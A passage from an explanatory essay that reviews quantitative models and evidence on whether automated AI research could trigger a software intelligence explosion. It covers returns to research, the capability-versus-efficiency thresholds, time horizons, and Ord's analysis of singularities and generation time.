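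Whether an explosion is possible depends heavily on which version is closer to the truth. If *σ* is above 1, an explosion requires only that *λ* be larger than *β*. If *σ* is below 1, an explosion in Whitfill and Wu's model requires *β* to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case human researchers could set off an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. The published margins of error are little help in choosing between the versions, because each describes the uncertainty that would remain if its version were correct. Even after allowing for errors in the data, the standard errors are only 0.66 and 0.42, so neither margin comes close to covering the other estimate.

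### Papers, payrolls and *r*

To estimate *r*, researchers need to know how much research was done and how much the software improved. Ho and Whitfill counted published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language modelling, and compared the growth in papers with how fast each field's software improved. The central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. According to Chan and colleagues, the 90% interval for language models (1.07 to 3.21) lies entirely above 1, while those for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and reinforcement learning (0.38 to 2.71) include values below 1.

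Chan and co-authors average *λ* and *β* across the three fields to work out how suddenly progress would speed up after full automation. The averages are *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, so each doubling of software efficiency takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

But a *λ* of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they never duplicated each other's work and made each other more productive. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope that the ratio *λ*/*β* is more reliable than its parts. Even a reliable ratio wouldn't make the calculation reliable, because the speed of an explosion depends on the difference between *λ* and *β*. With *λ* = 0.75 and *β* = 0.54, the ratio is the same, but progress takes two and a half years to become ten times as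 fast.

Ho and Whitfill's other estimate replaces papers with figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. If software efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate, the standard equation implies that *r* is its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research input. They express growth rates as natural logarithms, so that tripling every year is a rate of 1.1. The inputs are:

- Software efficiency grew at a rate of 1.1, or threefold a year.
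- Spending on computing power grew at 1.3, or 3.7-fold a year.
- Staff grew at 0.85, or 2.3-fold a year.
- Computing power gets a weight of 0.67 and staff a weight of 0.33, based on their shares of OpenAI's research spending.

The result is

*r* = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

This is about half the paper-count figure for language models and just below the threshold. Small revisions can move it back above the threshold. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that OpenAI's spending on computing power was growing threefold a year as of November 2026. Using that rate instead of 3.7-fold, and changing nothing else, raises *r* to 1.08.

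The rate of software progress is far less certain than the rate of spending. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The range is wide partly because researchers often don't know how much computing power went into a model, and partly because tests of ability quickly become too easy to be useful for comparing models over many years. Statistical methods that fill these gaps need assumptions, such as that every company has equally good software at any given time. Without that assumption, a published growth rate could be as much as nine times lower.

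All these estimates of *r* also include growth in computing power. Holding it fixed, with *σ* = 1, multiplies *r* by labour's share of the input, so Ho and Whitfill cut *r* to a third. The table repeats the OpenAI calculation for different rates of software progress:

| Software improvement per year | *r* | *r* with computing power fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3-fold | 0.96 | 0.32 |
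| 10-fold | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 50-fold | 3.4 | 1.1 |

After the cut, every central estimate based on paper counts is also below 1. The highest, for language models, falls from 1.9 to 0.6. Chan and colleagues' calculation of a tenfold pace assumes that computing power does not hold research back. With the cut, the same values of *λ* and *β* would make progress slow down. The right size for the cut depends on *σ*. The cut would be unnecessary in the long run if *σ* were 2.58, and too small if *σ* were near zero.

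### Counting the wrong things

Ho and Whitfill have doubts about both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. The Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, uses residual connections, a technique heavily inspired by work on computer vision. Counting only language papers omits the effort behind that technique, but adding every computer vision paper would include a lot of work that had no effect on language models. The OpenAI figures similarly omit academic research that OpenAI drew on. Academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the estimated growth of research input and raise *r*.

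The output data included only an average rate of software progress for each field, so the estimates required assuming that the rate was constant. But the arrival of reasoning models may have sped up progress.

It is also unclear how much of the measured progress came from research. Epoch AI describes experiments comparing the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design that it replaced. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient when both were trained with 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶. So a company that had invented nothing since the Transformer would still have appeared to make software progress as its training runs grew. Estimates of *r* include those gains as results of research, but the gains would stop if the supply of chips were fixed.

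Extrapolating the comparison to 10²³ operations gives an efficiency gain of more than 20,000-fold, mostly from the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. But the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ operations, so the extrapolation extends five factors of ten beyond them. Growth in training runs also can't explain all of the improvement in AI abilities, which continued over a year in which training runs grew little. Better data is probably the easier explanation for that year's improvement.

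These corrections move estimates of *r* in opposite directions. Older estimates assumed that software improved threefold a year, so a true rate of tenfold would raise them. If much of the improvement came from larger training runs, the estimates should be lower. The net effect is unclear. In Epoch AI's article, the writer personally came to think an explosion less likely after reviewing the evidence, though still possible.

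Even with better records, the equation may not apply to an explosion. Jones's model describes an economy in which research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, whereas an explosion would multiply research effort by many factors of ten within a few years. Ho and Whitfill also note that allowing for smarter researchers could change *r* in either direction. If a researcher who is twice as smart contributes far more than two ordinary researchers, *r* should be higher. But intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, so measuring progress by intelligence would make *r* lower.

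### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, rejects the assumption that enough ordinary researchers can always match a brilliant one, and describes AI progress with two measures instead of one. *Capability* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. With *A* for the level of AI technology,

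share of tasks that only people can do = *A*^(−*μ*)

efficiency = *c* × *A*^*η*

A 1% improvement in technology shrinks the human-only share by *μ*% and raises efficiency by *η*%. The number *c* only sets the scale. Research needs all the tasks, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. The parameter *σ* measures how well one task can replace another. Tadepalli sets it at 0.61, a value borrowed from an economic model of automation because nobody has measured it for AI research.

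An explosion requires rapid improvement in both the share of research tasks AI can do and its efficiency at them. Suppose AI becomes ever more efficient at half of all research tasks but never learns to do the rest. Even with unlimited AI labour, total research output would be only about six times what people could produce alone, because the remaining tasks would limit it.

Greater capability alone also has a limited effect. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 1,000. If AI learns to do every task but gets no more efficient, the company has the equivalent of at most 2,000 researchers, because automation just divides the same computing power among more tasks.

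There is a separate threshold for each measure:

efficiency returns = *λη*/*β*

capability returns = *λμ*/((1 − *σ*)*β*)

The efficiency returns and the capability returns must both be above 1 for growth to keep accelerating, and the smaller one determines how strongly. The efficiency returns are *r* applied to the cost of running AI systems. The capability returns measure how quickly automation raises the limit imposed by human-only tasks. AI never takes over all the research in this model, but an explosion is still possible if the human share shrinks fast enough. Researchers can therefore try to estimate both returns now, while people still do part of the work.

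### From time horizons to research tasks

Nobody has published a list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it has released only the totals. Tadepalli estimates the rate of automation from METR's time horizons instead.

The conversion treats human working time as the only thing that makes a task hard. An AI with a time horizon of eight hours can then do every task shorter than eight hours and none that is longer. To turn this into a share of research work, Tadepalli needs to know how working hours divide between short and long tasks, and assumes that tasks above four hours follow a *Pareto distribution*:

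share of hours in tasks longer than *T* is proportional to *T*^(−*k*)

Under this distribution, doubling *T* always reduces the share by the same proportion. Tadepalli estimates *k* at 1.31 from the METR tasks that people have completed under timed conditions. Since 2^(−1.31) is about 0.4, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Four doublings would leave less than 3% of it.

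METR's doubling time of 131 days corresponds to a growth rate of 1.93 a year. About 46% of this growth came from better software and the rest from more computing power, so only the 46% counts towards a software explosion. With staff at the leading companies growing at a rate of 0.86, the capability returns are

(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

or 3.45 before rounding the inputs. The 0.39 is 1 − *σ*. For efficiency, Tadepalli combines four estimates into a growth rate of 0.92 a year, so the efficiency returns are 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07.

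By these figures, capability is improving more than fast enough for an explosion, while efficiency only just reaches the threshold. For comparison, Tadepalli lists published estimates of *r*, including 0.83 for computer chess. Ho and Whitfill point out that chess has much better data on progress than other fields, because ratings track the programs' strength each year. So the estimate from a field with unusually good records is below 1, though chess programs may be a poor guide to language models.

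### An explosion in 49% of draws

Tadepalli tested how well the data support these figures by drawing the six inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published estimates. The 95% intervals were 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability returns and 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency returns. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. Only the efficiency returns were too low in 37%, only the capability returns in 7%, and both in 7%.

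The 49% is the share of draws from distributions that Tadepalli chose to cover the range of published evidence, and Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. Wider or differently centred distributions would give another figure. The data are also noisy and come from past AI development. An estimate of the probability would have to account for the chance that the model itself is wrong, which the draws leave out.

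The more useful result is that, of the six inputs, the rate of efficiency progress matters most. Learning its exact value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while learning the other five inputs together would remove only 24%. The remaining 31% depends on how efficiency progress combines with the other inputs. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

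By contrast, learning the exact growth rate of time horizons would remove almost none of the uncertainty, because the capability returns are usually well above 1 whichever rate in Tadepalli's range is correct. Forecasters argue about METR's doubling time more than about any other number. It matters a great deal for when AI could take over research, but in this model it hardly affects whether an explosion follows.

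The four estimates of efficiency progress differ widely:

| Basis of the estimate | Growth rate per year | Weight | Efficiency returns if correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running AI at a fixed test score | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Computing power to train language models | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Computing power to train image classifiers | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Training gains that do not depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

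The estimate in the last row excludes improvements that work better in larger training runs, which also make estimates of *r* hard to interpret. Dropping this estimate and dividing its weight between the other training estimates would raise the efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 1.24. Using it alone would rule out an explosion. The estimate in the first row is closest to what the model needs, but it relies on the prices of a few openly available AI models between April 2024 and November 2025. A company could measure this much better by recording each year how much computing power its best models need to do a fixed set of research tasks.

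Until someone does, the central estimate is a weak basis for policy. Tadepalli suggests that governments wanting to slow AI progress could target efficiency, and calculates that lowering the efficiency returns by about 6% would rule out an explosion in the model. The required reduction would be 60% at the top of the 95% interval and zero at the bottom.

### Where the assumptions give way

Assuming that task lengths follow a Pareto distribution is the weakest step in converting time horizons to task shares. Only 15 of the timed tasks are longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. If task lengths followed this distribution over the whole range, *k* would be about the same whatever minimum length was used to fit it. But *k* is 1.31 for tasks longer than four hours, 0.73 for those longer than two hours, and 0.52 for those longer than one hour. The four-hour estimate may be high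 partly because METR's collection has few very long timed tasks, while real research includes projects that last for months.

With *k* at 0.52, each doubling of the time horizon would automate 30% of the remaining work instead of 60%, and the capability returns would fall from 3.45 to about 1.4. Setting *σ* to zero, so that no research task can make up for another, has almost the same effect. Capability still passes the threshold after either change alone, but making both changes lowers its returns to about 0.5, which is below the threshold. Both values are at the edge of Tadepalli's ranges, so the finding that capability is improving fast enough is fairly robust but not certain.

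A rough check suggests that METR's tasks are not much like AI research. Tasks longer than four hours account for 74% of the working hours in Tadepalli's sample. With a time horizon of 40 hours, about where the best AI system stood in November 2026, the fitted distribution leaves only 4% of research hours to people. Yet Anthropic reported that in August its AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision. Part of the gap arises because a time horizon requires AI to succeed only half the time, and because companies take a while to hand over work that AI can do. The formula for the capability returns also uses only how fast the human share shrinks, so an error in the size of that share may not matter. But if the division of hours between short and long tasks is wrong, the estimated speed is probably wrong too.

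Tadepalli also assumes that *μ* and *η* stay constant however advanced AI becomes, but the last few research tasks may be much harder to automate than the earlier ones. If people always had to do 5% of the tasks, research output could never exceed about 2,000 times what people produce alone with *σ* at 0.61, or 20 times with *σ* at zero. Tadepalli's definition of an explosion requires growth to keep accelerating without limit, so neither case counts as one. A company might still make years of progress in months before reaching the 2,000-fold limit. The thresholds therefore show whether acceleration would last in the model, but not how much progress would come before it ended.

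AI that does a task better than any person counts only as more efficient at that task. This leaves out one route to an explosion that other forecasters emphasise, in which AI becomes far better than people at choosing what to research.

The most serious omission is computing power for experiments. In Tadepalli's model, chips only run automated researchers, who never have to wait for an experiment. In Ho and Whitfill's OpenAI calculation, if experiments count for two-thirds of research input, total input has grown at a rate of 1.15, and the efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to 0.80. If computing power for experiments then stays fixed, the returns fall by another two-thirds, to 0.27. The same two steps reduce the capability returns from 3.45 to 0.86. Both returns would then be too low for an explosion, and efficiency would have to improve about 30-fold a year to reach its threshold.

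Tadepalli acknowledges the omission and presents the model as an account of what AI labour can contribute. The omission also limits the ranking of what to measure, because a sensitivity analysis can only compare inputs that are in the model. Efficiency progress ranks first among the six inputs Tadepalli included, but the strength of the experiment bottleneck could matter as much or more. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of that strength range from negligible to complete.

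Some of the missing data already exist inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. Those figures would replace the one-third ratio that Whitfill and Wu had to assume, and would give Ho and Whitfill a better weight than one taken from a single company's budget. The figures would not show what happens when a company gains many more researchers but no additional chips, because no company has been in that position.

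## When the shape of the equation decides the answer

Even with perfect company records, a forecaster would still have to choose an equation, and that choice can decide the answer. The standard model makes the speed of progress proportional to a power of software efficiency:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*p*

Here *k* sets the pace and *p* is the exponent 1 + *λ* − *β*. Growth is exponential if *p* is exactly 1. If *p* is above 1, *A* reaches infinity at a finite date. The equation therefore cannot describe growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite at every date. In the August 2026 paper on intelligence explosions, Ord shows that this restriction comes from choosing a power law, and that other equations behave differently.

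The roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier been surprised by how easily a power law produces a singularity. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he solved the equation for exponents of the form 1 + 1/*n*. If *A* and *k* both start at 1, *A* becomes infinite at time *n*. With time in years, that happens after one year for an exponent of 2, ten years for 1.1 and a hundred years for 1.01. Lowering the exponent postpones the singularity but removes it only at 1 or below.

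### Between exponential and infinite

With an exponent of 1.1, the speed of progress is *A* × *A*^0.1. While *A* is fairly small, *A*^0.1 is almost the same as 1 + 0.1 log *A*, where log is the natural logarithm. A forecaster could therefore use *A* × (1 + 0.1 log *A*) instead, and would have trouble telling the two equations apart at first. Starting from 1, they give these values of *A*, with an exponential for comparison:

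| Year | Speed = *A* | Speed = *A*(1 + 0.1 log *A*) | Speed = *A*^1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.86 | 2.87 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 9.15 | 9.31 |
| 5 | 148 | 657 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 8,100 | 2.2 million | 10 billion |
| 10 | 22,000 | 29 million | infinite |

The middle curve grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. Ord uses the simplest equation of this kind, d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*. Its solution is a double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially.

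The difference comes from how quickly the doublings speed up. With *A*^1.1, the first doubling takes eight months and each later one takes 93% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. With the logarithm, the percentage growth rate rises by the same amount at every doubling, so the doubling times eventually shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The terms of that series approach zero, but their sum grows without limit. The 101st doubling takes about six hours under the power law and about a month under the logarithmic equation.

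The same reasoning gives a general test for any equation of the form d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*). Rising by a small amount d*A* takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*), so the time needed to climb from the starting level *A*₀ to infinity is

*t** = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), from *A*₀ to infinity

The curve reaches infinity at time *t** if the integral is finite, and never does otherwise. Ord calls a finite integral the *blow-up condition*. The condition also requires *f*(*A*) to stay above zero, since otherwise growth would stop. For *f*(*A*) = *A*², starting at 1, the integral is 1. Starting above 1, it is infinite for *A* log *A* but finite for *A*(log *A*)².

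Moravec had found this boundary by trial and error. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), he let knowledge drive computing power and computing power drive knowledge. A singularity appeared somewhere between computing power proportional to knowledge and computing power proportional to its square. He could not solve the equations in that region and guessed that growth there would be "non-computably rapid". In 2003 he solved one, with a speed of *x*(1 + log *x*), and got an ordinary double exponential. Squaring the logarithm produced a singularity. Multiplying instead by the logarithm of the logarithm gave a triple exponential, which has no singularity.

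A logarithm of this kind could have a real cause. Ord suggests that *A* might be the number of AI researchers, each contributing in proportion to the logarithm of that number because they benefit slightly from each other's work. Ray Kurzweil proposed the same form in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. He reasoned that a network such as the internet becomes more valuable to each user roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its size. He also had data showing that computing power had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle of the century and every year by the time he wrote.

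Kurzweil's data show a rising growth rate, which a hyperbola would also produce. He ruled out the hyperbola because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes a similar restriction by some growth theorists, who accept a model only if knowledge neither becomes infinite nor starts from zero at a finite date. Among power-law growth models, only exponential growth meets both conditions, so they rule out an explosion before anyone looks at data. Sandberg objects that a simplified model doesn't have to hold for all time.

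Ord thinks the zone between exponential and singular growth is narrow for smooth equations. Duplicated work or increasingly scarce ideas could easily push a process out of it. He would have treated it as a footnote, but the same distinction became much more important once he accounted for how long each improvement takes.

### Improvement in rounds

In a differential equation, every tiny improvement immediately speeds up the next one. In practice, someone has to design, train and test a better system before it can help with research. Ord compares this to a microphone picking up sound from its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. A smooth equation works well enough for steps that short, but in AI research they may last months.

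*Generation time* is the time one round of the self-improvement loop takes. Suppose each round adds *A*² to *A*, and that *A* starts at 1. The values after each round are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If a round takes three months, *A* passes three million after 15 months and ten trillion after 18. But *A* is finite after every round, and only finitely many rounds fit into any period. Under the corresponding smooth equation, d*A*/d*t* = *A*², *A* reaches infinity in three months, the time the first round takes to bring it from 1 to 2.

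So no growth rate is high enough to produce a singularity at a finite date if the generation time is fixed, or if it varies but never falls below some minimum. The doubling time can still shrink towards zero. In the fifth round of the example, *A* grows 1,807-fold in three months, doubling about every eight days. A shrinking doubling time, such as the one METR has measured for time horizons, is therefore no evidence that growth is singular.

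If rounds can get shorter without limit, a singularity becomes possible again. Ord proves that it requires two things:

- The lengths of all the rounds must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time.
- The gains from all the rounds must add up to an infinite total.

The gains can shrink from one round to the next, as long as their sum grows without limit. The rounds have to shorten fast enough that their total length is finite. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on shorten too slowly, because their sum is infinite, while rounds of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 years and so on shorten fast enough.

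### Solomonoff's machines, with and without a floor

The classic example of shrinking rounds is an argument about computer speed. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years while people do the engineering. Then AI systems take over, and they think as fast as their computers run. The first doubling takes them two years. After it they think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. The total is

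2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 1996 article that infinitely many doublings would happen by the end of year four. Chalmers (2010) quotes the passage in *The Singularity*. Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021 and later marked the article obsolete.

The idea came from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, whose own model was a little more complicated. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that the rate of decline was proportional to the number of computer scientists, human or artificial. Money spent on computers added artificial ones. At the highest of the three spending levels he considered, the number of computer scientists became infinite after about 4.6 years. With a tenth of the money it took about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5. Solomonoff thought the infinity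 showed that the equations would break down, and instead predicted growth of "at least 100" times in the 11-year case.

Chalmers treats increasing speed and increasing intelligence as separate processes that can work together. If each generation of machines is twice as fast as the last and also 10% more intelligent, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within four years. If every generation took the same time to develop, these gains would give only exponential growth, so the singularity results from each generation taking less time than the last.

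Now suppose that rounds cannot get shorter than some minimum. A training run can take three months, so one version has a floor of three months and another a floor of one month. Each completed round still doubles the speed:

| End of year | No floor | One-month floor | Three-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | infinite | 64 | 32 |
| 5 | – | 262,000 | 512 |
| 6 | – | 1.1 billion | 8,192 |

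The three versions are identical for the first three years. With a three-month floor, the acceleration ends after three and a half years, when the rounds stop getting shorter. Growth is then exponential, with four doublings a year, compared with one every two years at the start. Chalmers's machines would be about 61% more intelligent than the first ones at the end of year four, and would improve by 46% a year after that.

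Ord considers it more plausible that progress starts as an exponential driven by people, then accelerates as automation shortens the rounds. Once the rounds are about as short as they can be, progress continues as a faster exponential until it approaches some ceiling and levels off.

Whether there is a floor, and how low it is, depends on the loop. In Ord's examples, a loop takes decades if it involves a new chipmaking technology, months if it involves a better way of training models, and seconds if it involves rewriting the tools around a model. He expects the fastest loops to run out of gains soon, because each improves only a small part of what makes AI good at research. This seems likely, but nobody has tested it. Ord's theorem also describes a single loop, while an AI company runs many at once. If quick improvements to tools and prompts could keep adding to research output between training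 runs, the effective generation time would be much shorter than a training run. The shorter training runs that Eth and Davidson expect would also lower the floor, though not to zero.

Moravec's later work shows that the argument can work even if the machines' speed grows more slowly than doubling every round. If the *n*th generation is *n*² times as fast as the first, rounds that start at two years add up to about 3.3 years. If it is only *n* times as fast, the total is infinite. A floor on the length of a round makes the total infinite in both cases, because the rounds eventually stop shrinking.

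### The scale of measurement

AI ability also has no natural unit, a difficulty Lewis raised about time horizons. Chess players have Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If a program gains 100 points every year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a factor of 1.78 a year. If the two start even, after 20 years the program has gained 2,000 points and the odds are 100,000 to one. The linear and exponential descriptions are both correct, and Ord says it is unclear which better describes progress in chess.

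The choice of scale affects claims that progress is faster than exponential. If a measure grows as a double exponential, its logarithm grows exponentially, and the logarithm of that grows linearly. Two forecasters could look at the same systems and disagree about whether progress was accelerating, just because one had taken logarithms.

Whether growth is singular depends less on the choice of scale. If a measure rises past every finite level by some date, so does its logarithm. Forecasters could therefore agree on whether a singularity was coming without agreeing on whether to measure odds or ratings. This is an advantage of Ord's classification, but it concerns behaviour at infinity and helps little in interpreting a few years of data.

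The measures also stop agreeing when one of them has a maximum. Suppose an AI makes a mistake in one task out of 100, later in one out of 1,000, and finally never. The average number of tasks between mistakes goes from 100 to 1,000 to infinity, while its success rate goes from 99% to 99.9% to 100%. Physicists call this kind of infinity a *coordinate singularity*. It comes from the choice of measure and doesn't require anything physically impossible.

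Ord points out that METR's time horizon is a measure of this kind. An AI with an infinite time horizon could do the sort of computer task in METR's collection with perfect reliability, however long the task. It might still lack creativity or be unable to keep learning, and another system might solve harder problems with far less computing power. So when a forecast uses a faster-than-exponential curve for time horizons, as *AI 2027* does, the date at which the curve becomes infinite isn't the date of infinite intelligence. An infinite time horizon also wouldn't necessarily shorten the rounds of research, because it measures how long a task an AI can handle, not how fast it works.

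### What measured returns can settle

The two accelerating curves in the first table start with identical returns, meaning that a 1% rise in *A* speeds up progress by 1.1%. One curve becomes infinite after ten years and the other never does. A forecaster could not tell which one to expect from any measurement at the start, however precise.

Measuring for longer would help a little in telling the two equations apart. The returns stay at 1.1 forever under the power law but fall slowly towards 1 under the logarithmic equation, reaching about 1.06 after five years and several hundred-fold growth. Current data are far too rough to show such a difference.

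Low returns do not rule out an explosion either. Suppose the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of *A* until *A* reaches 100, and to the square of *A* after that. If *A* starts at 1 and grows by 100% a year at first, a forecaster would measure returns of 0.5 for 18 years while the growth rate steadily fell. Ten years later, *A* would be infinite. Such a change is plausible for AI, since returns could rise when AI systems take over work that people used to do.

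Ord therefore concludes that returns measured over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless the forecaster makes strong assumptions about the functional form. Returns above 1 are still limited evidence for an explosion, and returns below 1 are limited evidence against one. This applies to all the estimates of *r* based on papers, payrolls and computing budgets. Even if they showed which side of the threshold AI research is on, they would not settle whether an explosion will happen.

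Ord's example is a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. A forecaster who assumes a power law will take this for the start of a hyperbola, but a hyperbola fitted to the first two months would become infinite before the end of the third. If the monthly rate instead keeps rising by ten percentage points, growth never becomes infinite, though the measure grows about 310-fold in one year and about 80-million-fold in two.

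The example also shows the limits of Ord's conclusion. Someone planning for the next year would care much more about the 310-fold growth than about whether the curve had a singularity. Measured returns are often good enough over short periods, and the choice of equation makes a large difference only when the forecast runs well beyond the data. The two accelerating curves in the first table differ by less than 2% after two years, and by a factor of 1.6 after five, when both have grown several hundred-fold.

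Generation time can matter sooner, because a smooth equation that works well while each round adds a few per cent becomes a poor approximation once it predicts a doubling within a single round. In the earlier example with *λ* = 0.75 and *β* = 0.5, the doubling time fell from six months to three by the fifth doubling. If a round takes three months, the equation stops being reliable at about that point, after 22 months and 32-fold growth. It predicts infinity after 38 months, which is far outside its reliable range.

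### Limits that come before infinity

Whether growth is classified as singular or non-singular depends on what happens as *A* or time goes to infinity, and Ord admits that no real process will get that far. Progress could stop at the physical limits of computing, at the best that neural networks can do, or at the limits of the available training data. It could also stall much earlier because of some weakness in the AI that started the process. One contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a collection of replies to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, writes that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". This term is subtracted in the equation and is negligible at first but large later, so the curve bends into an S.

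A model with a singularity can fit past acceleration well and still be useless for predicting when the acceleration will end. Sandberg describes several attempts to fit the history of human population with a hyperbola, *N* = *C*/(*T* − *t*), which becomes infinite at time *T*. The best known, which Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published in 1960, put *T* at 13 November 2026. Population growth had been accelerating for centuries, and the hyperbola described that well. But population has been below the curve since about 1970, and when the predicted day came, a little over eight billion people were alive.

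Ord hopes the distinction between singular and non-singular growth will remain useful for processes that stop early, but a pair of examples from the paper gives reason for doubt. In the first, the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3 years and so on, and each multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. This produces no singularity, because the lengths of the rounds have no finite sum. In the second, the *n*th round lasts 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n* to *A*. This does produce a singularity, because the rounds shrink very slightly faster and their lengths therefore have a finite sum.

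Ord uses the pair to show that the length of the rounds matters more than the gains. For any practical purpose, though, the first process is the explosive one, even though it has no singularity. If *A* starts at 1, the first process passes 10^600 in just over two years. The second takes about 100 years to reach its singularity. It has added only about 69 to *A* after 50 years, and about 461 a year before the singularity.

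So whether growth becomes infinite at a finite date is a poor guide to how fast or how dangerous a takeoff would be. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) notes that the economist William Nordhaus tested the singularity hypothesis against economic data without separating this kind of growth from growth that stays finite at every date. That probably mattered little, because the two can look very similar in a finite record.

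Ord does not present the result as reassuring. If automation made research ten times faster and never accelerated it further, a decade of ordinary progress would happen every year, with many of the same dangers as an intelligence explosion. The podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026) reports that Ord told him recursive self-improvement probably won't cause such an explosion, but the mathematics alone doesn't establish that. It shows that one kind of explosion requires the length of each round of improvement to shrink towards zero, but not how much AI could improve before the rounds stop getting shorter.

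The most useful result for practical forecasting is that generation time is also worth measuring. The standard equation has no term for it, so better estimates of *λ* and *β* would not have revealed the omission. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report how long their rounds currently take, especially for a model's initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows. A record of those times would show whether automation was shortening the rounds, and by how much, well before anyone could tell which equation the growth was following.

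## Experiments, and the theory needed to read them

Ho and Whitfill's estimates of *r* fell on both sides of the threshold. They concluded that forecasters had already learned most of what they could from modelling and statistical analysis of existing records, and would now learn more from experiments. An experimenter can change one thing and hold the rest fixed. AI companies rarely do this because they want every part of their research to improve at once.

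### What Ho and Whitfill want to test

One proposed experiment would give groups of researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and measure how much progress each group makes. Suppose groups with ten times the computing power, but no more people, make 4.6 times as much progress. Computing power then has a weight of about two-thirds in research, because 10^(2/3) is about 4.6. Finding the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, would take at least one more set of groups, with 100 times the computing power. The second tenfold increase would bring another 4.6-fold gain if *σ* is 1, but a smaller gain if *σ* is lower, because people would have become the scarce input.

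Another proposal is to test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, researchers need few large experiments, and a fixed supply of chips is less of a bottleneck. The test would help to choose between Whitfill and Wu's two conflicting estimates of *σ*, which differ in whether the relevant input is computing power or large experiments.

Ho and Whitfill also want to separate the effects of better data from those of better algorithms. Studies of published models can't do this well, because companies usually change both together. An experimenter could train an old and a new algorithm on old data, then repeat this with new data. Suppose reaching a certain score takes 100 units of computing power with the old algorithm and old data, 50 with only the algorithm changed and 20 with only the data changed. The algorithm then accounts for a twofold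 gain and the data for a fivefold one. Ho and Whitfill would think an explosion less likely if most progress came from data, but they would not rule it out, since AI systems can also filter data, write new problems and build training environments.

Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to settle the debate. Testing whether a method works in the largest training runs requires a run of that size, which few organisations can afford. Forecasters would also still need a model to apply the results. An experiment that varies computing power 100-fold over a few weeks covers a much smaller range than an explosion would. Davidson raised the same objection to economists' estimates of *σ*.

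### Whether the best ideas need large computers

*How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest post for Epoch AI, describes a small study of the question of scale. A five-person team at XLab, a research group at the University of Chicago, reviewed the literature on past algorithmic advances and ran some small tests of its own. The team found that the advances that most improved large systems also took the most computing power to find and check, so researchers could not simply have developed them on small models and scaled them up. Josephson concludes that this makes a software intelligence explosion harder to achieve.

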